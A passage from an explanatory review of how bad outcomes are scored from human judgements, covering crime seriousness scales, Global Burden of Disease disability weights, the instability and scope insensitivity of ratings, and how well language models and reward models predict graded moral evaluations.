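| Person trade-off | say how many cases of one outcome are as bad as one case of another | ratio, in people | twice as many cases are twice as bad |

Category ratings are the easiest to collect. Gottfredson (1981), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, got usable answers from 1,024 American students who rated 162 offences from 1 to 15. A rating can't go above 15, however terrible the crime, and the answers bunched somewhat at the ends. Gottfredson therefore used the normal curve again, to estimate how wide each category was. An impulsive killing of a stranger was rated the most serious offence. Practising medicine without a licence was rated about as serious as hijacking an airplane, which makes it doubtful that the students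 were using one clear standard. Gottfredson noted that every major attempt to scale seriousness had assumed a single dimension, and that nobody had systematically tested that assumption.

The sociologist Robert Merton put the problem more bluntly in a passage that Gottfredson quotes: "Is one homicide to be equated with ten petty thefts?" He went on to ask about a hundred thefts and a thousand, and thought we might feel that the question is nonsense.

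In magnitude estimation, people assign numbers in proportion to how strong something seems. S. S. Stevens, who also classified the types of measurement scale, developed the method for sensations such as loudness. If one tone seems twice as loud as another, the listener gives it a number twice as high. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied the method to crimes. Their index gives 26 points for a death, 7 for an injury that puts the victim in hospital and 1 for a minor injury. The points within an incident are added together, so 26 minor injuries score the same as one death.

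Such sums require not only a ratio scale but also that harms combine by simple addition, so that two identical robberies are exactly twice as serious as one. The criminologist Ken Pease and two colleagues tested this in the 1970s by asking people to judge harms separately and together, and concluded that the judgements did not add up in this way. Gottfredson, who had studied the question with other colleagues, said that the elements of an offence combine in complex ways, and he kept aggravating circumstances out of his descriptions as far as he could. He also reports that magnitude estimates and category ratings put crimes in much the same order, which supports the order but not the figure of 26.

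Willingness to pay has a natural zero and a unit that everyone understands. But a rich person may offer $10,000 to avoid a sprained ankle while a poor person can't raise that much to save a leg. Averaging their offers can therefore give more weight to the sprained ankle than to the lost leg.

The standard gamble applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem directly. If someone would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a cure, their present state scores 0.9 on a scale from death (0) to full health (1). The results differ from those of the time trade-off, the method behind the EQ-5D values. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) call this difference persistent in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. One proposed explanation is that people are not risk-neutral about how long they live.

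The person trade-off puts different harms on one scale by finding how many people must be spared one harm to equal sparing one person another. If preventing five cases of an illness is as good as preventing one death, each case is a fifth as bad as a death. This calculation depends on the principle that the total harm is proportional to the number of people affected. Someone who would save one life before curing any number of headaches can't give a number at which the two are equally good.

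### Scoring illness for the whole world

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, is the largest attempt to score bad outcomes from public judgements. To add early deaths to years of illness, the study gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equal to death). With a weight of 0.2, five years with the condition count as much as one year lost to early death.

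At first a few experts set the weights. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten evaluated 483 states of health for the 1996 version. According to *Disability Weights*, they used person trade-offs to agree on weights for 22 conditions, then placed the rest by comparison with these. Nine other panels repeated the exercise, and their average correlated well with the original. Turner and colleagues describe one form of the question, which asked panellists to compare the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending disabled people's lives. But critics objected to the method and to letting so few health professionals speak for everyone.

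Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed members of the public for *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, in person or by telephone, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered on a website. Each question briefly described two people in everyday language and asked which was healthier. The 220 health states made 24,090 possible pairs, so each person saw only a small random selection.

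The researchers analysed 379,492 answers with probit regression, which is in effect Thurstone's normal-curve method for data with many missing pairs. Acute schizophrenia got the highest weight, 0.76, followed by severe multiple sclerosis at 0.71. Mild anaemia got 0.005, and more than a quarter of the health states had weights below 0.05.

Answers from different countries were very similar. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the results from all surveys together, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because every survey is part of the total it is compared with. Comparing two surveys directly avoids this problem, and the correlation was still 0.89 between the website, where 93% of respondents had higher education, and Tanzania, where 1% did. However, the list runs from mild hearing loss to severe paralysis, and Salomon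 and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree about such extremes while disagreeing about particular conditions. A later household survey in Cape Town produced weights that differed significantly from the 2012 set, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*.

### The word "healthier"

The main criticism is that the new survey measures loss of health rather than loss of well-being. Blindness can transform a person's life, but many people would hesitate to call a blind person unhealthy. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 before the survey to about 0.20 after it. Salomon and colleagues chose to measure health partly because they expected views about it to vary less between societies. Turner and colleagues report the objection that countries may agree only because the question is so narrow, and that the agreement might disappear if people judged how much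 a condition harms a life.

The weights are also very sensitive to the descriptions. In the 2012 results, complete hearing loss scored 0.033, slightly less than a tension headache at 0.040. The description had left out the difficulty deaf people have communicating with others. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added this difficulty to the description and surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 when the revised description mentioned incontinence.

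Adding a few words to the description of the same condition multiplied its score by six. Large samples had made the old weights precise, but the descriptions were still incomplete. For the states that both versions shared, the new weights had a correlation of 0.992 with the old ones, which mostly reflects unchanged descriptions and an analysis that pooled the old answers with the new.

The 2015 study also bears on Thurstone's weak point. Within one survey, 7,810 people saw the same pair of states twice, in the first question and the fifteenth, and 29% changed their answer. So some of the disagreement that the method converts into distance comes from individuals wavering, as his theory describes. We can't tell from the pooled shares how much of the rest is lasting disagreement between people.

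### Placing death on the scale

Comparisons between illnesses don't set the scale's zero or unit, just as Thurstone's didn't. To set them, the 2012 study had some website visitors answer a version of the person trade-off, covering 30 of the states. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues repeated the method in Europe and describe their version of the question in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (2015). It asks which health programme produces the greater benefit, one that prevents 1,000 rapid deaths or one that prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 cases of a lifelong illness. If people are evenly split at 5,000 cases, one case is about a fifth as bad as a death, and the illness gets a weight of 0.2.

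These answers gave a first estimate of the weights for the 30 states. Salomon and colleagues converted the estimates to log-odds, ln(weight / (1 − weight)), and fitted a straight line between them and the scores from the comparisons. They used the line to calculate a log-odds value for each of the 220 states, then turned each value back into a weight. Working in log-odds keeps every weight between 0 and 1. It also makes equal distances on the comparison scale correspond to smaller differences in weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. They chose this curve because earlier sets of weights had followed a similar pattern, but their respondents' comparisons would have fitted other curves equally well.

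The anchoring questions failed in the European survey. At 1,500 cases, the second programme is better only if the illness has a weight above 0.67, while at 10,000 cases any weight above 0.1 is enough. The share of people choosing it should therefore have risen steeply with the number of cases, but it rose by only 12 percentage points among people with less education and 19 among those with the most. The answers also varied little between mild and severe illnesses. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the question may not suit an online survey of the general public.

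People may find it much harder to compare illnesses with death than with each other. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* found a similar pattern with another way of valuing health. When participants repeated the task, 83% gave the same answer about whether death or the worst state of health was preferable. But the numbers that placed death on their scales barely agreed from one occasion to the next, with an agreement score of 0.12 out of a possible 1.

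The 2015 revision kept the anchor from the first website survey. The household surveys had never included the anchoring questions, so Salomon and colleagues could not tell whether people in different countries weigh illness against death in the same way. Researchers have since collected national sets of weights. For example, *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan, and *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) surveyed 3,994 people in the Netherlands. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* shows that the global study's 2021 edition still used weights from the two earlier rounds of surveys. Its estimates of how many years of illness equal a year lost to death are therefore based on one set of questions about 30 conditions,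 which volunteers answered on a website in 2010 and 2011.

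## How stable human ratings are and how well they track amounts

Learned scores are built from people's answers, and the second assumption is that these answers reveal how good outcomes are. If so, an outcome should get much the same score when people rate it a week later, alongside different outcomes, or on a different kind of scale, and its score should rise when more is at stake. But some people in the European health survey changed their answer when asked the same question again.

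### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life a patient would gain and the time spent waiting. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order to make the pairs harder to recognise.

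In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs, which divided the participants. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two given occasions only about 76% of the time. Most surveys of this kind ask each question once, so researchers can't tell a person's usual answer from a lapse.

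People took longer over their unusual answers on all three hard pairs, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. People wavered more when the two patients' priorities were close, roughly as Thurstone assumed a single judge would. Some of the wavering is therefore useful information about how far apart the priorities are.

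Ratings on a scale change more often than verdicts. In one experiment, 288 people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about the experiment, reports that an average of 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% changed enough to alter the verdict. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, so the difference between a 5 and a 6 from one person on one day means very little.

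The same problem affects graded preferences between chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had people compare answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later, and they preferred the same answer again in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested reward models. Ten people is a small sample, but dropping slight preferences generally makes the remaining preferences more reliable and discards the small differences that a graded score is supposed to capture.

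Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option changes the results of such surveys substantially. In two AI training datasets, the researchers looked for people who rated similar prompts inconsistently. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Removing them also moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100.

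Random inconsistency would mostly cancel out in a large average, so a shift of this size suggests that the inconsistent raters lean in one direction. But the prompts were similar rather than identical, so some raters may have noticed a real difference between two prompts, and the filter will discard their answers along with the careless ones.

### Outrage and dollars

American juries can punish a company by ordering it to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. These awards have a reputation for being unpredictable. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked whether jurors disagree about the wrongdoing or only about the money.

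Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county, as they explain in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), a less technical account of the same study. Each person read ten cases in which an injured customer had sued a company and already won $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the company in every case and the severity of the injury in four of them, which made 28 versions. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how much the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

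Men and women, rich and poor, young and old, and Black, white and Hispanic respondents agreed closely about punishment. The groups ranked the 28 versions in almost the same order, and their average ratings typically correlated at 0.99. This correlation somewhat overstates how closely individuals agreed, because averaging hides their disagreements and because cases ranging from nearly blameless to appalling make a high correlation easier to get.

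Simulated juries were a harder test. For each version, the researchers drew 12 people's answers at random and took the median as the verdict. Then they did it again with fresh draws and checked how well the two sets of verdicts agreed:

| What the jurors gave | Correlation between two sets of 12-person juries | With 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
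| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case that got the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale. The scale from 0 to 6 has labels at both ends, whereas dollars start at zero but have no upper limit, and nobody tells jurors how much money corresponds to how much outrage. In laboratory magnitude estimation, researchers usually supply a reference item with a fixed number, called a modulus. Without one, each person has to choose a unit. For example, one juror might award $200,000 in one case and $500,000 in a worse one, while another awards $10,000 and $25,000. They agree that the second company deserves two and a half times the punishment, but their awards in each case differ by a factor of twenty.

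A developer can estimate the scale each person uses, and correct for it, if each person has rated many cases. But with only one rating per person, the developer cannot calculate whether a high number comes from a terrible case or from a juror who tends to give numbers in the millions.

The choice of scale also changed what people took into account. The size of the company had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings, but the average award was about $526,000 against medium-sized companies and $1,010,000 against large ones. More severe injuries raised the average award from about $728,000 to $1,171,000, but had only a small effect on punishment ratings and none on outrage ratings. The outrage ratings were very consistent, but they would be useless for scoring outcomes because they didn't vary with how badly the customer was hurt.

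### When the stakes grow and the score barely moves

In the early 1990s, economists asked shoppers in Atlanta malls how much their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover ponds of waste oil where migratory birds die. One group read that covering them would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope.

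The oil company Exxon paid for the study, as it did for the one on punitive damages. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defends surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods, but finds several faults with this one. Shoppers, many of them young, filled in the questionnaire by themselves in a mall. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which makes the first two sound nearly the same. A few very large offers distorted the averages. After trimming the extremes, Carson found that offers rose significantly with the percentage of birds saved. He still accepts that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity if one is willing to rely on a quick survey in a mall.

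His reanalyses suggest that people respond to amounts, but far less than proportionally. On the line he fitted to the trimmed data, saving 2% of the birds is worth about a third more than saving almost none. A smaller study put the same questions to people who thought aloud as they answered. Without the two largest offers, the averages rose from $54 to $62 to $88, a 1.6-fold increase for a hundred times as many birds. In a third study, people offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area, which had about a tenth of the land, and $79 to protect all 57.

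This may be reasonable. Carson notes that economic theory requires people to pay more for more of something they want, but doesn't specify how much more. Someone who cares about the survival of a species has little reason to pay a hundred times as much to save 2% of it as to save 0.02%. The same pattern is harder to defend for human deaths, if each death matters as much as the last.

Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that people in these surveys are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. That satisfaction doesn't grow much with the number of birds. Carson replies that motives don't matter as long as people would really pay. He blames insensitivity on poor surveys, and counts more than 30 other tests that asked separate groups about different amounts. The wider dispute has lasted decades. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024)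 concedes one mistake in his earlier criticism of a paper by three economists, one of whom worked on the bird study. He defends most of another eleven alleged mistakes as standard practice.

A system that learned the bird study's averages as scores, with 0 for saving no birds, would make strange choices. It would give a 50% chance of saving 200,000 birds a score of 44 and saving 2,000 for certain a score of 80, so it would choose the certain 2,000 over a gamble that saves 100,000 on average.

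Moral ratings can track amounts. In 2010, Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they rated how morally acceptable it was to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. They varied the size of the group and the probability that its members would die if nobody acted. The ratings responded to both, and so did activity in parts of the brain that combine size and probability in other decisions. Shenhav told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that many of these regions play a similar role when people and animals choose between ordinary goods such as food and money.

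The shoppers named a sum of money for birds, while the people in the scanner rated the acceptability of an act that affected human lives. But the most important difference between the two studies is probably that each shopper saw only one number. The people in the scanner saw the numbers change from one question to the next, so they could hardly miss them. Carson recounts that Kahneman used this difference to explain why survey researchers hadn't noticed insensitivity sooner, since their experiments had shown each person several amounts.

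It is unclear whether ratings are more accurate when each person sees several numbers or only one. Seeing several may help people express a concern for amounts that they already have, or it may just show them what the experimenter is interested in. Ratings that rise with the number of lives also need not rise in proportion, and on a scale with a maximum they can't keep doubling each time the number of lives doubles.

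### Alone or side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that people can reverse their preference when they see two options together instead of separately. In one experiment, he used two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary.

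A count of deaths or years of illness can be hard to judge without another count to compare it with, while a vivid detail about one victim is easy to judge alone. People who rate outcomes one at a time will therefore tend to give the detail too much weight. Showing outcomes side by side makes the numbers easier to judge, but it can also exaggerate differences that nobody would notice when living with just one of the outcomes.

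The punitive damages study tested this by giving each person the first case alone in a separate envelope, before the other nine. When people judged a case alone, they tended to put it near the middle of the scale. With other cases for comparison, they rated serious cases as more serious and mild cases as milder. Sunstein and colleagues considered this a much smaller problem than the variation in dollar awards. Still, a reward model trained on isolated ratings would underestimate the gaps between outcomes.

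Comparison brings a difficulty of its own, which is that a rating depends on which other items are in the set. The psychologist Allen Parducci explained this in the 1960s with his range-frequency theory. In his account, a rating is a compromise between two positions. The range position is how far the item lies between the lowest and highest items in the set. The rank position is the share of the other items that lie below it. With equal weights:

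rating = 100 × ½ × [(value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (items below it) / (number of other items)]

Suppose people rate how bad accidents are from 0 to 100, and for simplicity that they go only by the number of deaths. Two groups see different sets, and each set includes an accident with 20 deaths:

| Deaths in the accidents shown | Range position of 20 deaths | Rank position of 20 deaths | Rating of 20 deaths |
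|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 62.5 |
| 0, 20, 50, 80, 100 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 22.5 |

The same accident drops by 40 points because it appears among worse ones. In the second set, an accident with 50 deaths is exactly in the middle on both measures and gets 50. If a developer pools the two groups' ratings, 20 deaths (62.5) will appear worse than 50 deaths (50), even though every rater thinks more deaths are worse.

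The order within each set is always right, so pairwise comparisons between items that the same person saw together avoid this error. The error can still arise when a developer constructs comparisons afterwards by checking which of two ratings from different sets is higher.

### Which remedies work

Sunstein and colleagues used their own data to test a remedy for erratic awards, in which juries would give only a punishment rating from 0 to 6 and a formula would convert it to dollars. They fitted the formula to the whole sample's answers, separately for medium and large companies. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to the whole sample's median award than the juries' own dollar figures did. In the typical case, the juries' own figures had more than twice the error. The formula was fitted to the same people whose awards it predicted, so the gain would probably be smaller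 with new jurors. The formula also can't show whether the typical award is right, because it only reproduces that award.

Reference points also make ratings more consistent. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment on awards for pain and suffering, led by Michael Saks, in which some participants learned the average award for similar injuries, the usual range or the sums awarded in four similar cases. Their awards varied much less. But people also award more when the plaintiff asks for more. A reference point makes raters agree partly by pulling their ratings towards it, so whoever chooses it has some control over the result.

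Ratings are less likely to depend on the other cases being rated when each grade has a verbal definition. Each of the five sepsis grades describes a course of illness, so a patient who died can't move up to grade 3 just because the other patients did worse. However, the grades treat all outcomes within a grade as equal.

Discussion between raters made dollar awards worse. Kahneman and colleagues also ran an experiment with more than 500 mock juries and over 3,000 people. Deliberation made large awards much larger and small awards even smaller, so the juries' awards were no more predictable than those of individuals.

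Asking a person the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces the effect of wavering. If two ratings from the same person correlate at 0.66, as in the sacrifice dilemmas, a standard formula predicts that two averages of four ratings each would correlate at about 0.89. This assumes that the errors on different days are independent. If a misleading label such as "less than 1%" pushes a rating down, it will do so every time, and the average will be stable but too low. Repeats also cost money, and the kidney study suggests spending it on the hard pairs, since people hardly ever change their answers to the easy ones.

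## How well models predict graded human evaluations

Even perfectly consistent raters can judge only the outcomes they are shown, so the third assumption is that a model can predict from their judgements how people would judge other outcomes. Researchers test this by hiding some human judgements from the model and comparing its predictions with them. The results range from near-perfect to barely better than guessing, depending on which judgements they hide and how they score the predictions.

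### Pleasantness scores from ranked pairs

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples for testing language models. Most require a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. The utilitarianism task instead requires a score for how pleasant a situation is for the person in it.

Online workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, the narrator learns of a cancer diagnosis either on their birthday or, worse, on their wedding day. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers threw out those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

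The researchers did not collect numerical ratings because a utility scale has no fixed zero or unit, so there is no correct number for a model to predict. A coarse scale would also make it hard to separate scenarios that are almost equally good or bad. For example, two different cancer diagnoses might both get 1 out of 10.

The model reads each scenario separately and gives it a score. Training then reduces the following quantity, called the loss, across all the pairs:

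loss = −ln(probability that people prefer the better scenario)

The Bradley–Terry model uses the two scenarios' scores to calculate the probability that the better one is preferred. If the better scenario scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the better scenario scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

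The researchers then checked how often each model put new pairs in the right order:

| Method | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Averaging the meanings of the words | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

The hard test excludes examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. Some methods scored below 50% on it because those cues were misleading in the remaining pairs.

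Individual scores contain errors that these percentages don't show. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, but winning $101,101 scored only 11.5. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than the narrator's severe car accident, and a system built to raise this score would act on that mistake. Workers had ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for one person, so the training pairs offered little guidance about the deaths of billions.

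### What models know without moral labels

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them on moral ratings. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked how much they can get right without seeing any human labels. They tested four open-weight models that had learned only to predict text, using an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization:

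1. Give random labels, such as "true" or "false", to a few moral claims.
2. Propose a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one.
3. Check how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and remove contradictions such as "A is better than B" alongside "B is better than A".
4. Keep changes that improve the overall fit, and occasionally accept one that doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
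5. Train the model further on the labels it ends up with.

On everyday moral verdicts from ETHICS, the algorithm raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96%. Further training on the algorithm's labels worked about as well as training on human labels for most of the ETHICS tasks. The researchers also used the algorithm to train a reward model on about 199,000 examples from another collection of moral judgements. The reward model's accuracy was between 71% and 75%, close to that of one trained on human labels.

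The pleasantness pairs were the hardest part for every model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 60% for Mistral-7B and from 76% to 82% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. ALBERT had reached 81.9% in 2020, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the later test used a small sample and a true-or-false format. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on these pairs to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The pairs themselves may also contribute. In one, it isn't obvious whether playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother is more pleasant when he giggles whenever he is caught or when he gets tired enough to nap without whining.

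Although the models had no human labels, the text they learned from is full of human moral judgements and may have included ETHICS, which has been public since 2020. The algorithm also needs a concept that is already prominent in the model. It finds a consistent way to sort examples, but that may not be by moral value, so a developer still needs human judgements to check.

### A correlation of 0.95

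The best-known success comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used 464 scenarios that people had already rated in five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. After seeing 16 other scenarios, GPT-3.5 rated the 464 from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. In one of the five papers, which allowed a breakdown by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 in every group.

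A model with such a high correlation can still put many close cases in the wrong order. Suppose the human averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the model's rating equals the human average plus a random error. A correlation of 0.95 then means the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The model will order two scenarios correctly more than 99% of the time if their human averages are 3 points apart, but only about two thirds of the time if they are half a point apart.

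GPT-3.5's mistakes did not look random. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while the model didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases involve competing considerations. Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral scenarios may be easy for language models because the important features are easy to see: someone acts on purpose, causes damage and hurts a vulnerable victim. A model that scores outcomes can't always use those features, because some outcomes, such as deaths in a flood, aren't intended by anyone.

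Average ratings also hide disagreement among raters. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models' uncertainty was a poor guide to which scenarios were controversial. Given one controversial and one clear-cut scenario, the models were more uncertain about the controversial one between 56% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that models reproduced the range of human responses better than with the usual prompts when they were asked for the standard deviation of people's ratings and the share of people who would give each answer.

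### Learning from 25 rated actions

A system that adapts to its user can't ask for thousands of ratings, and it shouldn't do harm while it learns. Wynn and colleagues studied this problem with 50 one-line actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action's morality from 0 to 100. The learning agent could try only 25 of the actions at first. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from a random selection of these, and its reward was the chosen action's score plus a little noise. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

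The agent predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions. If stealing candy had earned a low score, it predicted low scores for similar actions. The researchers took these similarities from 20 language models and measured how closely each model's similarities matched human judgments. Agents with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions, and fewer that scored below 50, both during learning and with the unseen actions. Matching human judgments of how similar the new actions were to the rated ones mattered most.

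In a control experiment that rewarded the agent for choosing actions with long descriptions, human-like similarities were no longer the best choice. They therefore seem to help because they capture something people care about, not because they come from generally better models. The results were similar for ratings of other values, such as honesty and fairness. But human-like similarities did not significantly help the agent predict how difficult an unseen action would be; difficulty may depend more on the person. The study is small, and its scores were averages over raters, so the agent never had to learn from one person's erratic answers.

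### Different actions in the same situation

A system that acts on a score mostly compares options within one situation, as the sepsis system does when it chooses between treatments for the same patient. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison with 21,977 short descriptions of actions set in 8,444 computer-generated pictures. Usually three people rated how morally acceptable each action was in its setting, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

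The setting can change how people judge an action. One picture shows an overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight. People rated accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger in this setting as neutral, even though the action sounds risky on its own. They rated pressuring someone to drink from the bottle in the same picture as clearly worse.

These are the results when the researchers asked six models for a rating without giving examples:

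| Model | Ranking score (NDCG@5) | Correct order within a picture | Unacceptable action rated below an acceptable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.937 | 55% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.942 | 59% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.941 | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.944 | 56% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.946 | 58% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.948 | 58% | 63% |

In the two right-hand columns, ties count as half correct, so random guessing would score 50%. The middle column includes only pairs of actions whose average human ratings differ by at least a point. Across all the prompts the researchers tried, accuracy on these pairs ranged from 53% to 62%.

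NDCG@5 scores look excellent because the measure penalizes wrong orderings only lightly. It comes from research on search engines and gives more credit for a highly rated item the nearer it is to the top of a list. In its simplest form, it divides the rating of each of the top five items by log₂(position + 1), adds the results, and divides the sum by the sum for a perfect order. Suppose two actions have ratings of 4 and 2. The right order gives 4 + 2/1.585 = 5.26 and the wrong order gives 2 + 4/1.585 = 4.52, so the wrong order still scores 4.52/5.26 = 0.86. Tossing a coin to order every such pair would give an average score of 0.93, with half the pairs wrong.

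Park and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that models recover the coarse levels of acceptability but fail at finer comparisons. This partly fits the three proprietary models. The three open-weight models barely separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so their ranking scores are high mostly because the measure is lenient. All six models' ratings were off by 1.2 to 1.6 points on average. A model that always answered 4 would be off by only about 1 point, judging by the distribution of human ratings in the whole dataset.

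Disagreement between raters accounts for some of the difficulty. When the researchers compared each rater with the other two who rated the same actions, that rater got the order right 72% of the time. After they removed the actions with the most disagreement, this figure rose to 80%, but the best model reached only 66%.

Another possible explanation is that the models are bad at using pictures. They did worse when people had relied on the text to judge one action and on the picture to judge the other. Removing the picture often left a model's rating unchanged, even when its explanation had seemed to depend on what the picture showed. But vision can't be the whole problem, because the open-weight models got only about 60% of the pairs right even when people had relied on the text alone for both actions.

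Asking the models to reason step by step before answering didn't reliably improve their predictions, partly because their ratings became less varied. The share of Claude Opus 4.7's ratings in its two most-used categories rose from 63% to 79%, which produced more ties.

### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

A model can also predict moral ratings very well and still confuse moral goodness with other qualities. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this with 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They described each action in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, making 68 sentences. In another 68, they added an object of known price to the same actions, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist.

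How moral an action is says nothing about the grammar or the price in these sentences. People had no trouble keeping morality and grammar apart, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05. The models' moral ratings were also excellent and hardly depended on the grammar. The problems appeared when the models rated grammar and price:

| Model | Moral ratings: correlation with people's | Grammar ratings: correlation with people's grammar ratings / moral ratings | Price ratings: correlation with real price / people's moral ratings |
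|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.81 / 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.37 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.73 |

When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water. Proprietary models distinguished grammar from morality, but some of them still conflated morality with price.

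The researchers then examined the open-weight models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a sentence. They averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good actions and subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations that runs roughly from immoral to moral.

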